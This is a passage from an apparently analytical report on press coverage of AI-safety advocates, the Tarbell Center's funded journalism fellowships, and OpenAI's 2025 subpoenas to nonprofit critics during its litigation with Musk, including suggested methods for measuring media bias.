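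Gebru did work with another prominent critic, the philosopher Émile Torres. At a public Truthdig event, *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they discussed a paper they had written together, and Gebru recalled approaching Torres about it. Their paper popularised "TESCREAL", an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies that include effective altruism, and other critics then took up the word. Gebru and Torres published under their own names and told an audience how they came to collaborate, so this was an open alliance, though someone who noticed only the shared word might suspect hidden coordination.

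In the Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in policy jobs. Bordelon also wrote that the network was pushing officials to put the risk of an AI apocalypse at the top of their agenda, and that this focus could crowd out other worries and benefit the leading AI companies, some of which had ties to the network.

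The payments are well established. Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later put Open Philanthropy's first grant to Horizon at $2.9 million. The phrase "took over Washington" in the earlier article's headline is harder to support, since Congress alone employs thousands of people. Some effective altruists also complained that the earlier article portrayed the fellows as sympathetic to large AI companies only because their funder had ties to those companies.

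Fellows work for the offices that host them. To show that Open Philanthropy's money had changed a law, a reporter would need something like a clause that a fellow drafted and some reason to think the office would not have adopted it otherwise. A senator who gets a free adviser interested in extinction risk will probably hear more about that risk, which is a weaker but more reasonable concern.

Politico also covered AI companies' own influence, which one would not expect if those companies had been directing its coverage. In December 2022 it reported that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was helping to fund dozens of jobs in the Biden administration. Less than two months after the Horizon story, Bordelon reported that Google, Microsoft and other companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices. Politico regularly covers outside money for government staff, which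 is enough to explain why it wrote about Horizon.

There is some evidence that the advocates' opponents tried to interest reporters in such stories. In *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, published by the news site Semafor, Tani (2025) wrote that allies of "accelerationists", who want faster AI development with few restrictions, tried to draw media attention to effective altruists' influence on the Biden administration and on Democratic staff in Congress. Tani mentioned the Horizon story next, but named nobody who had pitched it and quoted no message. Even a documented pitch would show only that Bordelon had a source with an interest in the story, as reporters who cover lobbying nearly always do. Open Philanthropy tried to shape its coverage too. According to Tani, it was bothered by Politico's stories and hired more political communications staff.

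The Guardian's June 2024 article has the least to do with AI policy. Its headline was "Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties. FTX wants its $5m back." The group was Lightcone Infrastructure, whose venue in Berkeley, California, had hosted Manifest, a conference about forecasting. Much of the article was about Manifest's guests and what they had said or written elsewhere.

In *Against the Guardian's hit piece on Manifest*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2024) accused the newspaper of "bizarre factual errors" and said it had corrected one of them. Most of the post is about guilt by association. The blogger objects, for example, that the Guardian criticised the writer Razib Khan for having written for anti-immigration magazines, and that it found nothing against the physicist Steve Hsu except that people had protested against him.

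This is a fair defence of the other guests, because attending a conference does not commit anyone to the views of everybody else there. It is a weaker defence of the organisers, who chose whom to invite. Readers also needed to know the total number of speakers, because five with racist views out of ten would reflect on a conference much more than five out of a hundred.

Bentham's Bulldog also called the article the latest in a series of smears against effective altruists and rationalists, a related community interested in reasoning and AI risk. The evidence for a series is that the Guardian linked to earlier critical articles, including a New York Times article about the blogger Scott Alexander. The links show that the Guardian's reporters had read and reused earlier criticism, but not that the newspapers had agreed on anything. None of the critics of these three articles cited a message,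 a payment or a shared draft as evidence of coordination.

### How to measure hostile coverage

In principle, researchers can use content analysis to find out whether the press treats AI safety advocates worse than it treats comparable people, which three articles cannot show. They choose a set of articles by a fixed rule, and trained readers, called coders, sort the articles into categories.

A study's rule for selecting articles might be to take every article from ten named newspapers, between two dates, that contains "AI safety" or "Open Philanthropy". A list of articles that annoyed advocates would be useless for measuring how hostile the coverage is, because the articles were chosen for their hostility. Search terms can also distort the result. "Effective altruism" would bring in hundreds of reports on Bankman-Fried's fraud trial, and hostility towards him would be counted as hostility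 towards people who worry about AI.

Coders usually record frame and tone separately. The frame is the kind of story an article tells. An article about Horizon could present its fellows as scientific advisers, lobbyists or infiltrators while reporting the same names and dollar amounts. Tone is whether the article is favourable, neutral or hostile. Accuracy needs a separate code, because a hostile article can be correct in every detail.

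Judgements of tone are subjective, so researchers have two or more people code the same articles and measure how far they agree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two coders each read 100 articles:

| | Second coder: hostile | Second coder: not hostile |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: hostile | 73 | 7 |
| First coder: not hostile | 7 | 13 |

They agree on 86 articles, which sounds impressive. But each coder marked 80 articles as hostile, and two people who did that at random would still agree on about 68, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, removes the part that chance would produce:

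kappa = (0.86 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised a similar measure, advises researchers to aim for 0.8 and treats 0.667 as the lowest acceptable value for tentative conclusions. At 0.56, the coders are interpreting "hostile" rather differently, and the definition needs more work. The coders should also not know which outlet published an article or who paid its author, since they may have views about both.

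Suppose a careful study found that 40% of articles about AI safety funders were hostile. That figure would mean little alone, because reporters are suspicious of most billionaires who pay for policy work. The researcher would need a comparison group, such as articles about Schmidt's funding of government jobs or technology companies' funding of Senate fellows. If 40% of those articles were also hostile, the press would be treating safety funders like other funders of policy work. If only 15% were, the difference would need explaining, and either prejudice or a worse record among the safety funders could explain it.

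### What studies of AI news have found

Several studies have measured coverage of AI in general. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Fast and Horvitz paid online workers to rate passages about AI from thirty years of the New York Times, up to 2016. The passages were consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, but worries about losing control of AI grew in the later years.

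In 2018, British news coverage of AI drew heavily on industry, and not mainly on people who feared the technology. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) analysed 760 articles that six British news outlets published over eight months. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the people and organisations cited came from industry, almost twice as many as came from universities.

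*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examined 5,846 news articles from the twelve months around ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The study used a partly automated method to identify the roles AI plays in sentences, such as tool or threat. Media attention to AI rose tenfold in the six months after the launch, and articles gave more space to experts and political leaders and associated AI more closely with danger.

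None of these studies measured how the press treats safety advocates, so none can show whether Horizon or Manifest got unusually rough treatment. The tenfold rise in articles still matters to the argument about coordination, because it could increase criticism without any reporter becoming more hostile. If 1% of articles about AI criticise safety advocates, an increase from 1,000 to 10,000 articles would raise the number of critical ones from 10 to 100. The advocates would experience this as a sudden wave of attacks. A researcher trying to detect a change in attitude would have to measure the share of articles that are critical rather than the number.

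### The Tarbell Center and funded journalism

Opponents of the safety advocates also object to the press coverage, saying that donors who fear AI are paying for it. Their complaint centres on the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that pays reporters to write about AI in other organisations' newsrooms.

Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* describes a one-year programme, with three months of training followed by nine months at a news outlet. Most fellows earn between $75,000 and $120,000, and those with at least seven years' experience can earn up to $135,000. Past hosts include CBS News, Time and MIT Technology Review. Tarbell also gives grants to reporters for individual projects. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Tarbell announced a fund for whole news organisations and pledged $10 million to it by the end of 2027. According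 to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), the first grant was $480,000 for a video podcast at NPR, the American public radio network, with a separate $250,000 also going to NPR.

Nearly all of Tarbell's money comes from people who worry about AI. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a public database of AI safety grants, lists about $26 million in gifts since 2022. Coefficient Giving provided 89%, and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has long supported work on AI risk, provided 8%. Tarbell's leaders have similar backgrounds. Its founder, Cillian Crosson, went through a charity incubator with close links to effective altruism. Its operations director, Sawyer Bernath, used to run the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports academics who study such risks.

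Tarbell also owns Transformer, a publication that tracks the AI industry's campaign money and reported on the directors of Innovation Council Action. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* names Coefficient Giving as its main funder and promises editorial independence. Readers can check Transformer's totals against federal election records, but they have no similar way to check which stories it chooses to pursue.

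#### The Washington Examiner's charge

In late 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* accused a network of donors of paying to insert reporters into major newsrooms, where they write stories that amplify the donors' worries. The conservative outlet reviewed articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects, and that many of the articles took angles popular with safety advocates in effective altruism.

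The review gives no counts, no rule for deciding what an article is about and no figures for other AI reporters. It therefore can't separate the effect of Tarbell's money from the effect of covering AI in 2025, when any reporter on that beat would have written about chatbots and self-harm.

The examples also fit the charge poorly. They include deepfakes, cheating, bigoted chatbots and the electricity that data centres use. These are mostly the present-day harms that Gebru thinks effective altruists neglect, and that Bordelon thought talk of an apocalypse might crowd out. Such stories would do little for a donor who wanted more coverage of human extinction. The Washington Examiner conceded that fellows sometimes wrote about the benefits of AI, but added that the same reporters often wrote negative pieces too. It pointed out that negative headlines attract more readers, but that gives every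 newspaper a reason to print them, whether or not it has a Tarbell fellow.

Its argument about quantity is better. NBC News announced large layoffs in October 2025, a month after it took on a Tarbell fellow whose salary it did not have to pay. If outside money pays for reporters on AI but not on, say, county courts, readers will get more coverage of AI than the newsroom would have paid for itself. That could be true even if each article is fair and accurate. The number of fellows rose from seven in 2024 to 16 in 2025, which is few for the American and British press as a whole but quite a lot for the small number of desks that specialise in AI.

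#### OpenAI's complaint to NBC

One AI company is known to have complained to a newsroom about a Tarbell fellow. In October 2025, NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas. According to Tani, OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid for the reporting, not about the reporting itself. The author was a Tarbell fellow, and Tarbell had received money from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI and was one of the groups in the story. NBC then quietly added a note to the article about the connection.

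OpenAI's complaint had some merit, because the original article did not tell readers that one of the groups in it had given money to the organisation that paid its author. But the connection is weak, since the gift was $150,000, about 0.6% of the total in Manifund's database. Future of Life Institute's *Tarbell* (2025) describes it as support for Tarbell's grants to established journalists, which are separate from the fellowships. This separation weakens the connection but does not remove it, as with Anthropic's restricted gifts to Public First Action.

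Crosson told Tani that OpenAI was trying to discredit independent reporting instead of addressing the facts in it. OpenAI declined to comment. NBC should have disclosed the connection from the start, but that has no bearing on whether OpenAI sent the subpoenas. No one produced evidence that the Future of Life Institute had asked for the story. Tarbell publicly names its funders and pays fellows a salary, not a fee for each article. The case is therefore a newsroom's failure to disclose a connection, which is much less serious than a sponsor secretly paying for a message.

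#### How Tarbell says it protects independence

Tarbell's main promise is that neither it nor its donors control what fellows write. Crosson said that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles", and Tarbell says it chooses fellows for their journalism and understanding of AI, not their opinions. *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, from the hostile newsletter Dossier, describes further safeguards for Tarbell's separate grants for reporters. Independent judges score the applications, Tarbell's staff do not see stories before publication, and each finished story carries a disclosure.

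These rules are much the same as the usual ones for nonprofit journalism. Retraction Watch's *Our Editorial Independence Policy*, for example, adopts standards from the Institute for Nonprofit News that give donors no right to review articles.

A policy does not show whether an organisation follows it, but there is some evidence about practice. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and The Verge's parent company, who would not speak on the record, told Tani that fellows answer to the newsroom's editors and not to Tarbell. Coefficient Giving said that it is not involved in coverage decisions.

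A funder could keep all of these promises and still affect the news. Tarbell chooses its fellows and teaches them for three months before they start. Its donors can choose a subject, as the Future of Life Institute did when it described its grant as support for reporting on "current & future harms from AI". A reporter with such a grant is free to reach any conclusion about those harms, but probably won't use it for an article about how AI helps radiologists. Tarbell also sometimes offers a second year, and fellows who hope for one may avoid annoying the organization.

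Tani wrote that the fellows had produced scoops, including stories that were positive about AI and stories critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic, but that editors might still hesitate to take reporters whose salaries come from an organisation with a point of view. Semafor itself took on a Tarbell fellow in 2025 and ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

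### What comparison would show an effect

Researchers could test whether Tarbell's money slants the news, as critics charge and Tarbell denies. The simplest approach would be to compare fellows' articles with those of other AI reporters, but any difference might reflect the interests of the people Tarbell selects. A study would have to separate the effect of that selection from the effect of the funding.

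Tarbell's selection process offers a way to test whether the fellowship changes what its fellows write. Applicants take a work test, interview with Tarbell and then interview with newsrooms, and some who reach the last stage are not selected. These applicants are probably similar to the fellows in interests and ability. If both groups wrote about the same subjects in the same tone a year later, the fellowship would have had little effect on its fellows' writing. If the fellows wrote much more about catastrophic risk, the training or the placement would be a likely reason.

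A similar comparison works for newsrooms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of AI articles about catastrophic risk rises from 10% to 18% at newsrooms in the year after they take a fellow, and from 10% to 15% over the same period at newsrooms that asked for a fellow and did not get one. Events in the wider world then account for 5 of the 8 percentage points, and the fellows for the other 3. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without a fellow, which would be doubtful if, say, the first group had also been hiring more reporters to cover AI.

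The sponsor of another fellowship takes the opposite view of extinction risk. The Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, which announced nine new fellows for 2026–27, criticised Big Tech for "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". Each fellow gets up to $25,000 and must produce a plan for their reporting to have an impact. If sponsors' views shape coverage, Pulitzer and Tarbell fellows should write about AI differently even at the same outlet. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London has hosted Tarbell fellows and has a reporter among the new Pulitzer fellows, but two or three reporters at one outlet would be far too few to settle whether sponsors' views have this effect.

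Researchers could test for favouritism by comparing fellows' articles about Tarbell's backers, such as Coefficient Giving and Anthropic, with their colleagues' articles on the same events. Gentler treatment from the fellows would be good evidence of self-censorship.

Accuracy can also be measured. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommended a $10,000 gift to Tarbell. In a comment reproduced by Manifund, he wrote that the Tarbell journalists who had contacted him made fewer factual errors than other reporters and often asked critical questions. This is weak evidence, because Hobbhahn is both a source for these journalists and a donor to the organisation that pays them. Fact-checkers could test his claim about errors by counting them in articles by Tarbell journalists and by other reporters, without knowing who wrote each article.

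### Why a run of negative articles does not show coordination

The disputed articles mention the same donors and organisations, and several describe effective altruism as a movement with something to hide. These similarities would be expected if someone were organising the coverage, but they also arise in ordinary journalism, because reporters copy each other, use the same documents and write about the same scandals.

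Within a week, three other outlets repeated Politico's Horizon story, all crediting Politico. Miguel (2023) retold it the next day in *Big-money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, an article for the New American, a right-wing magazine. The Daily Caller News Foundation ran a version that called Open Philanthropy left-wing. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the story in Fortune's AI newsletter four days after the original. A count of hostile articles that week would therefore include the same investigation four times.

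The coverage also became harsher as more outlets picked up the story. Lazzaro wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", but Horizon had announced that its 2023 fellows were starting work in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks, and the Daily Caller News Foundation quoted the announcement. Each outlet added the slant its readers would expect, and didn't need instructions to do so.

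Critics also draw on the same public sources, many of them written by effective altruists. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, argues in *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, published by Techdirt, that the movement recruited people with talk of global poverty while its leaders cared more about AI. She cites a doctoral dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman and years of posts on three public forums, including a 2015 post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, said that existential risk could not be the public face of effective altruism. Any critic can find the same remarks by searching those forums, so two articles that quote them need not have a common organiser.

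(As evidence about the movement, the quotations have the problem that afflicts the Washington Examiner's review. Weiss-Blatt gives no count of posts that argued for openness, and one of the documents in the article is a 2019 guide that advised effective altruists to mention a wide range of causes so that newcomers would not feel misled.)

FTX's collapse is the biggest common cause of these articles. Gebru's essay appeared less than three weeks after the exchange went bankrupt in November 2022. Bankman-Fried was on trial when Politico published the Horizon story in October 2023. A court sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024, and the Guardian's article that June was partly about FTX's attempt to recover money. A bankruptcy followed by a trial, a sentence and an attempt to recover money gives reporters a reason to write about a movement every few months for years. These legal proceedings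 explain much of the timing of coverage that looks like a sustained campaign.

Shared wording needs the same caution. Dossier used the phrase "Fear Factory" in the subtitle of its attack on Tarbell, and Amuse on X, another hostile newsletter, used it in the title *The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It*. One author may have read the other, or both may have chosen the phrase because it was catchy. A shared mistake would be stronger evidence, because two people who independently look up the same grant are unlikely to get it wrong in the same way. Even then, one might have copied the other.

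The timing of the Washington Examiner's article on Tarbell is more suggestive. According to Tani, it appeared around the time Semafor began asking about the fellowship. One source may have offered the story to both outlets, and critics of effective altruism had been singling out Tarbell. Alternatively, someone Semafor called may have told the Examiner about its inquiries. The Examiner had also already written about Horizon, so it may not have needed a tip to cover Tarbell. It has continued to cover the subject, and in September 2026 *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) extended the charge to other organisations.

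An email in which one person sent both outlets the same list of fellows would prove that the outlets shared a source, but not that this person controlled what either published. The two articles are quite different. Semafor's credits the fellows with newsworthy scoops, while the Washington Examiner's treats their work as a product of their funding.

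## OpenAI's subpoenas to its nonprofit critics in 2025

The subpoenas that NBC News reported on in October 2025 grew out of a lawsuit between OpenAI and Elon Musk. OpenAI's lawyers issued them and one of its executives defended them in public, so their source is undisputed. People disagree about why OpenAI sent them to small nonprofits and why it requested so much information.

### How Musk's lawsuit reached outside groups

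In American civil cases, each side can gather evidence before trial, a stage called discovery. A company can demand documents from its opponent, and it can also subpoena anyone else who may hold relevant ones. A subpoena is legally binding, but the company's lawyers write and sign it themselves, usually without asking a judge first. A recipient who thinks it goes too far can ask the court to cancel it or can send a written objection. After an objection, the recipient can withhold the documents unless the company persuades a judge to order their release. A subpoena is therefore good evidence of what a company's lawyers wanted, but it isn't evidence that a court approved the request.

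Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, left its board in 2018 and later started a competitor, xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI and asked the court to stop a restructuring that would turn its profit-making arm into a more conventional company. OpenAI (2025) filed counterclaims on 9 April, accusing Musk of a "relentless" campaign that included press attacks, harassing legal claims and a sham bid for its assets. The bid, made that February, was for $97.4 billion. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said that Musk had approached Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, about joining the bid, and Meta told the court that it had not joined. In August, the judge let the counterclaims go ahead.

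The counterclaims gave OpenAI a reason to investigate whether Musk was funding its other critics. If he had secretly paid nonprofits to attack the restructuring, evidence of the payments would have helped OpenAI prove the campaign it alleged.

One nonprofit, the AI policy group Encode, had also entered the case voluntarily. In December 2024 it asked to submit an amicus brief, in which an outsider advises the court. According to its title, Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) supports only the part of Musk's request that sought to stop the restructuring.

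### Whom OpenAI served and what it demanded

OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofits including Encode, The Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), the campaign group Ekō and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, according to Field's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (2025). Encode received its subpoena in early August 2025, according to Krietzberg's *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (2025). The Midas Project received one on 19 August. The Future of Life Institute's president, Max Tegmark, received one personally that month, and the institute received its own on 2 October.

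Encode had three full-time employees. It had worked on SB 53, a California bill that requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. OpenAI sent one subpoena to Encode and another to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, personally. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's while he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later said that deputies often serve subpoenas part-time and that someone had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

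Early news reports described only questions about Musk and Zuckerberg. In October Kwon posted the full list of requests, which the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, transcribed:

| Request | What OpenAI wanted from Encode | Limited to Musk, his suspected allies or a bid for OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documents on any role Musk had in founding Encode | Yes |
| 2 | Documents on any part that Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute played in Encode's work concerning OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
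| 3 | Messages exchanged with any of them about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
| 4 | Documents on gifts, loans or investments from Musk, including possible ones | Yes |
| 5 | Records that identify every funder, with amounts and dates | No |
| 6 | Everything about OpenAI's governance or structure and possible changes to it | No |
| 7 | Everything about SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI | No |
| 8 | Documents on any role Musk had in an open letter to OpenAI | Yes |
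| 9 | Documents on Musk's February 2025 offer or any other bid for OpenAI | Yes |

Six of the nine requests fit the lawsuit reasonably well. Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute in 2015 helps explain why it was among the suspected allies. Request 5 also has some connection to Musk, because a donor could hide by passing money through another organisation, and a search for Musk's name would miss the donation.

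Requests 6 and 7 are much harder to explain in this way. Request 7 mentions coordination with Musk only as one example of what the documents might include. It would cover a text message from Calvin to a legislator about the bill's whistleblower protections, even if nobody connected with Musk had any involvement with the bill.

The Midas Project, which later investigated covert campaigning on the industry's side, had one employee, its founder Tyler Johnston. It had helped publish *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, and had organised the open letter in request 8. A process server went to Johnston's home in Oklahoma while he was in California, and he received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for himself and one for the organisation. OpenAI wanted the names of all his funders and all his documents on OpenAI's governance, structure and possible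 investments in the company. Kwon pointed out that this subpoena did not mention SB 53.

Johnston said a full answer would have required him to list every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring. In a later interview that Landymore reported for Futurism, he said OpenAI had asked for "every former employee we had spoken to". *The OpenAI Files* drew on confidential conversations with former employees, so the demand could have exposed critics inside the company as well as outside it.

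Like Encode, LASST was reportedly asked about legislation. According to Field, OpenAI requested all of LASST's documents on SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed in 2024, and AB 501, which might have blocked the restructuring. AB 501 is obviously linked to Musk's lawsuit. Musk's public support for SB 1047 is a weaker link.

### The charge of intimidation and Kwon's reply

Calvin made his account public on 10 October 2025, in the week before David Sacks accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to get favourable rules. He told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, that he had waited until Newsom signed SB 53 so that a fight between Encode and OpenAI would not distract from the bill. He said that OpenAI had used its dispute with Musk as a pretext to intimidate its critics and to imply that Musk was behind them all. He also said that Musk did not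 fund Encode and that nobody there had ever spoken to Musk.

Calvin accepted that a letter to Encode's office asking about its funders and Musk might have been in good faith. He objected to being personally subpoenaed, while the bill was still being debated, for his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Johnston said he would readily have answered a question about Musk's money. He suspected that OpenAI wanted to overwhelm him with paperwork while the attorneys general of California and Delaware decided whether to approve the restructuring.

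Kwon answered Calvin the same day. He wrote that Encode had sided with Musk in court and had not fully disclosed its funders, so OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a "commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". He called subpoenas a routine step that carries no penalty, and said that a group with no relevant documents could reply that it had none. He later extended the argument to The Midas Project and other groups, which had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring after Musk sued.

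OpenAI had given a similar explanation before Calvin spoke out. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, which summarizes reporting by the San Francisco Standard, reports that OpenAI attorney Ann O'Leary said the company wanted to learn whether the groups' backers held stakes in its competitors. That is a fair question in a political argument, since readers of Encode's campaign material might well want to know if a rival company had paid for it.

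Kwon reasoned that because several groups took the same side, someone may have organised them. This resembles the weakest arguments that advocates have made about hostile press coverage. The groups had a more obvious reason to agree, since many people who worry about AI thought a nonprofit should keep control of OpenAI. Delaware's attorney general had also filed an amicus brief in the case. Some of the subpoena recipients worked together on open letters and websites under their own names, and an open alliance like this does not require a hidden funder.

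OpenAI suspected a connection to Musk, who runs Tesla, partly because the chair of the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity lived in a house that belonged to a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The name was a coincidence; the elderly couple who owned the house said they had named the company after the street's former name.

Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI, challenged Kwon's account in more detail. He wrote that Encode's brief already contained information about its funding, and that companies very rarely subpoena a nonprofit for filing an amicus brief. LASST, Ekō and The Midas Project had not filed one, but all four groups had campaigned on the restructuring. Page disclosed that he had collaborated with several of them, but anyone can check his claims about the filings against the court record.

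His point weakens Kwon's first explanation, that Encode had invited scrutiny by joining the case, but it weakens the second less. If OpenAI suspected that a competitor was funding opposition to the restructuring, the groups opposing it were the natural ones to ask.

#### Dissent inside OpenAI

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the subpoenas in a personal capacity. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so possibly risked his whole career. Achiam agreed with Kwon that Musk was "certainly out to get us", but thought OpenAI could fight him with what was already public and work constructively on bills such as SB 53. He also worried that a company can misuse power through many borderline decisions that nobody challenges.

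Achiam's post shows that a senior employee found the conduct troubling. He described no meeting or message about the subpoenas and seems to have been reacting only to Calvin's account, so the post is not inside evidence of a plan to intimidate anyone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, suspected that almost nobody at the company knew about the subpoenas.

### What the court decided

Neither Calvin nor Kwon pointed to a ruling on the subpoenas to the nonprofits, but the court did limit OpenAI's discovery about the bid. In late August, Malay Mail (2025) reported, Musk's lawyers argued that he and xAI had already handed over documents about the bid, and that OpenAI's "expansive discovery" was irrelevant to that phase of the case. A judge who had earlier allowed discovery about the bid said the court was reconsidering after seeing "the scope of the discovery and potential discovery" that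 OpenAI was pursuing.

On 29 August a magistrate judge blocked further discovery on Musk's offer and any role Meta or Zuckerberg had in it. According to Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, the judge found that this discovery would have to wait. The order covers the subject of request 9 and parts of requests 2 and 3, but not SB 53, OpenAI's governance or the groups' other funders. thezvi told Kwon that the judge had admonished OpenAI for going too far. He was right about the company's discovery in general, but the order did not address the breadth of the requests to Encode.

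The groups also had a constitutional argument. The First Amendment restrains governments, not companies, but a court uses government power when it enforces a company's subpoena. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), a dispute over documents from a ballot campaign, the federal appeals court that covers California held that political groups can withhold internal campaign messages unless the other side shows that the messages are highly relevant and that its request is carefully tailored. Request 4, on Musk's donations, might have passed this test, but Request 7 would have had trouble because it covers every message about a bill, whether or not the message concerns Musk.

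OpenAI never had to defend request 7 before a judge. Encode objected to it, and Calvin said OpenAI did not reply. Kwon said that Calvin's lawyer had denied having some of the material and refused to respond to other requests. He added, "Discovery is now closed, and that's that." Neither man mentioned OpenAI asking a court to enforce the demand.

### What OpenAI found about Musk and what the groups paid

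OpenAI has not published any evidence that Musk funded or directed the groups' campaigns against it. Encode formally refused to give the company any documents, saying that Musk was not a funder. The San Francisco Foundation said it had told OpenAI months before being subpoenaed that it had no relationship with him. The Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year, which Johnston cited as a reason to doubt that Musk was behind it.

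These denials deserve more weight than social media posts, because a lawyer who gives a false answer to a subpoena risks punishment by the court. But they still come from the groups themselves, and OpenAI did not get to inspect all the records it wanted. Kwon complained that most of its questions remained unanswered. The subpoenas therefore did not rule out that some of the groups had taken a competitor's money, but they left OpenAI with no public evidence that any had.

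The trial did not produce evidence of who had funded the nonprofits either. OpenAI won in 2026 because the court found that Musk had sued too late, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang agrees with Plaintiffs’ motion to get depositions* (2026). That outcome did not depend on the nonprofits' funding.

The effects on the groups are better documented. Encode's lawyers worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance after the subpoenas arrived, but every insurer he approached turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. For an organisation that criticises wealthy companies, being unable to buy insurance may well be worse than a single legal bill.

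James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that complying with such requests would require extensive searches, and that asking a court to cancel the requests would cost as much as complying. He found it "really hard" to see how Musk's funding of nonprofits would be relevant to the lawsuit. The funding may be relevant to the counterclaims, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI also needed the groups' messages about legislation. Grimmelmann suggested that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees.

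Judith Bell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief impact officer, said the argument about subpoenas also drew attention away from the restructuring and the question of how much of the new company the nonprofit would own.

### What the breadth of the requests says about motive

The subpoenas are stronger evidence than anything in the disputes over press coverage because they are legal documents that OpenAI has authenticated, and they establish who acted and what the company demanded. They do not establish a motive, and at least four are plausible. OpenAI may have been trying to find out whether Musk funded its critics, to frighten them, or to learn their plans, or its lawyers may simply have made the requests as broad as they could.

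Requests 6 and 7 are the main evidence against the first explanation. A company that only wanted to find Musk's involvement could have asked for messages with Musk about SB 53 and would have had no use for Encode's other correspondence on the bill. Kwon replied that "all" is standard language that lawyers on each side expect to negotiate down. This is a reasonable account of how litigation often works, but it would be more convincing if OpenAI had answered Encode's objection with a narrower request.

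Standard language also doesn't explain why the subpoenas asked about different bills. OpenAI's lawyers asked about SB 53 in Encode's subpoena but not in The Midas Project's, and reportedly asked LASST about two other bills. Someone had apparently looked up what each group worked on, which makes a careless template less likely. But a diligent lawyer searching for Musk's influence would have looked up the same things.

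While SB 53 was under negotiation, OpenAI wrote to Newsom's office proposing that California treat companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined certain international frameworks. Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI from much of the law. Kwon said the company had not opposed SB 53 and had only offered comments to harmonise it with other standards. Either way, the private messages of the bill's supporters would have been useful to OpenAI's lobbyists. Bell suspected that OpenAI had subpoenaed her foundation to learn its strategy on the restructuring, and called the subpoena a "fishing expedition".

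The timing fits several motives. August was a critical month for SB 53 and for the attorneys general, but OpenAI was also collecting evidence then for its case against Musk. OpenAI apparently never tried to enforce the subpoenas, which is slightly stronger evidence that it wanted to worry its critics, since a company that badly needed the documents would probably have gone to court for them. But litigants often drop weak demands, especially after a judge has complained about the scope of their discovery.

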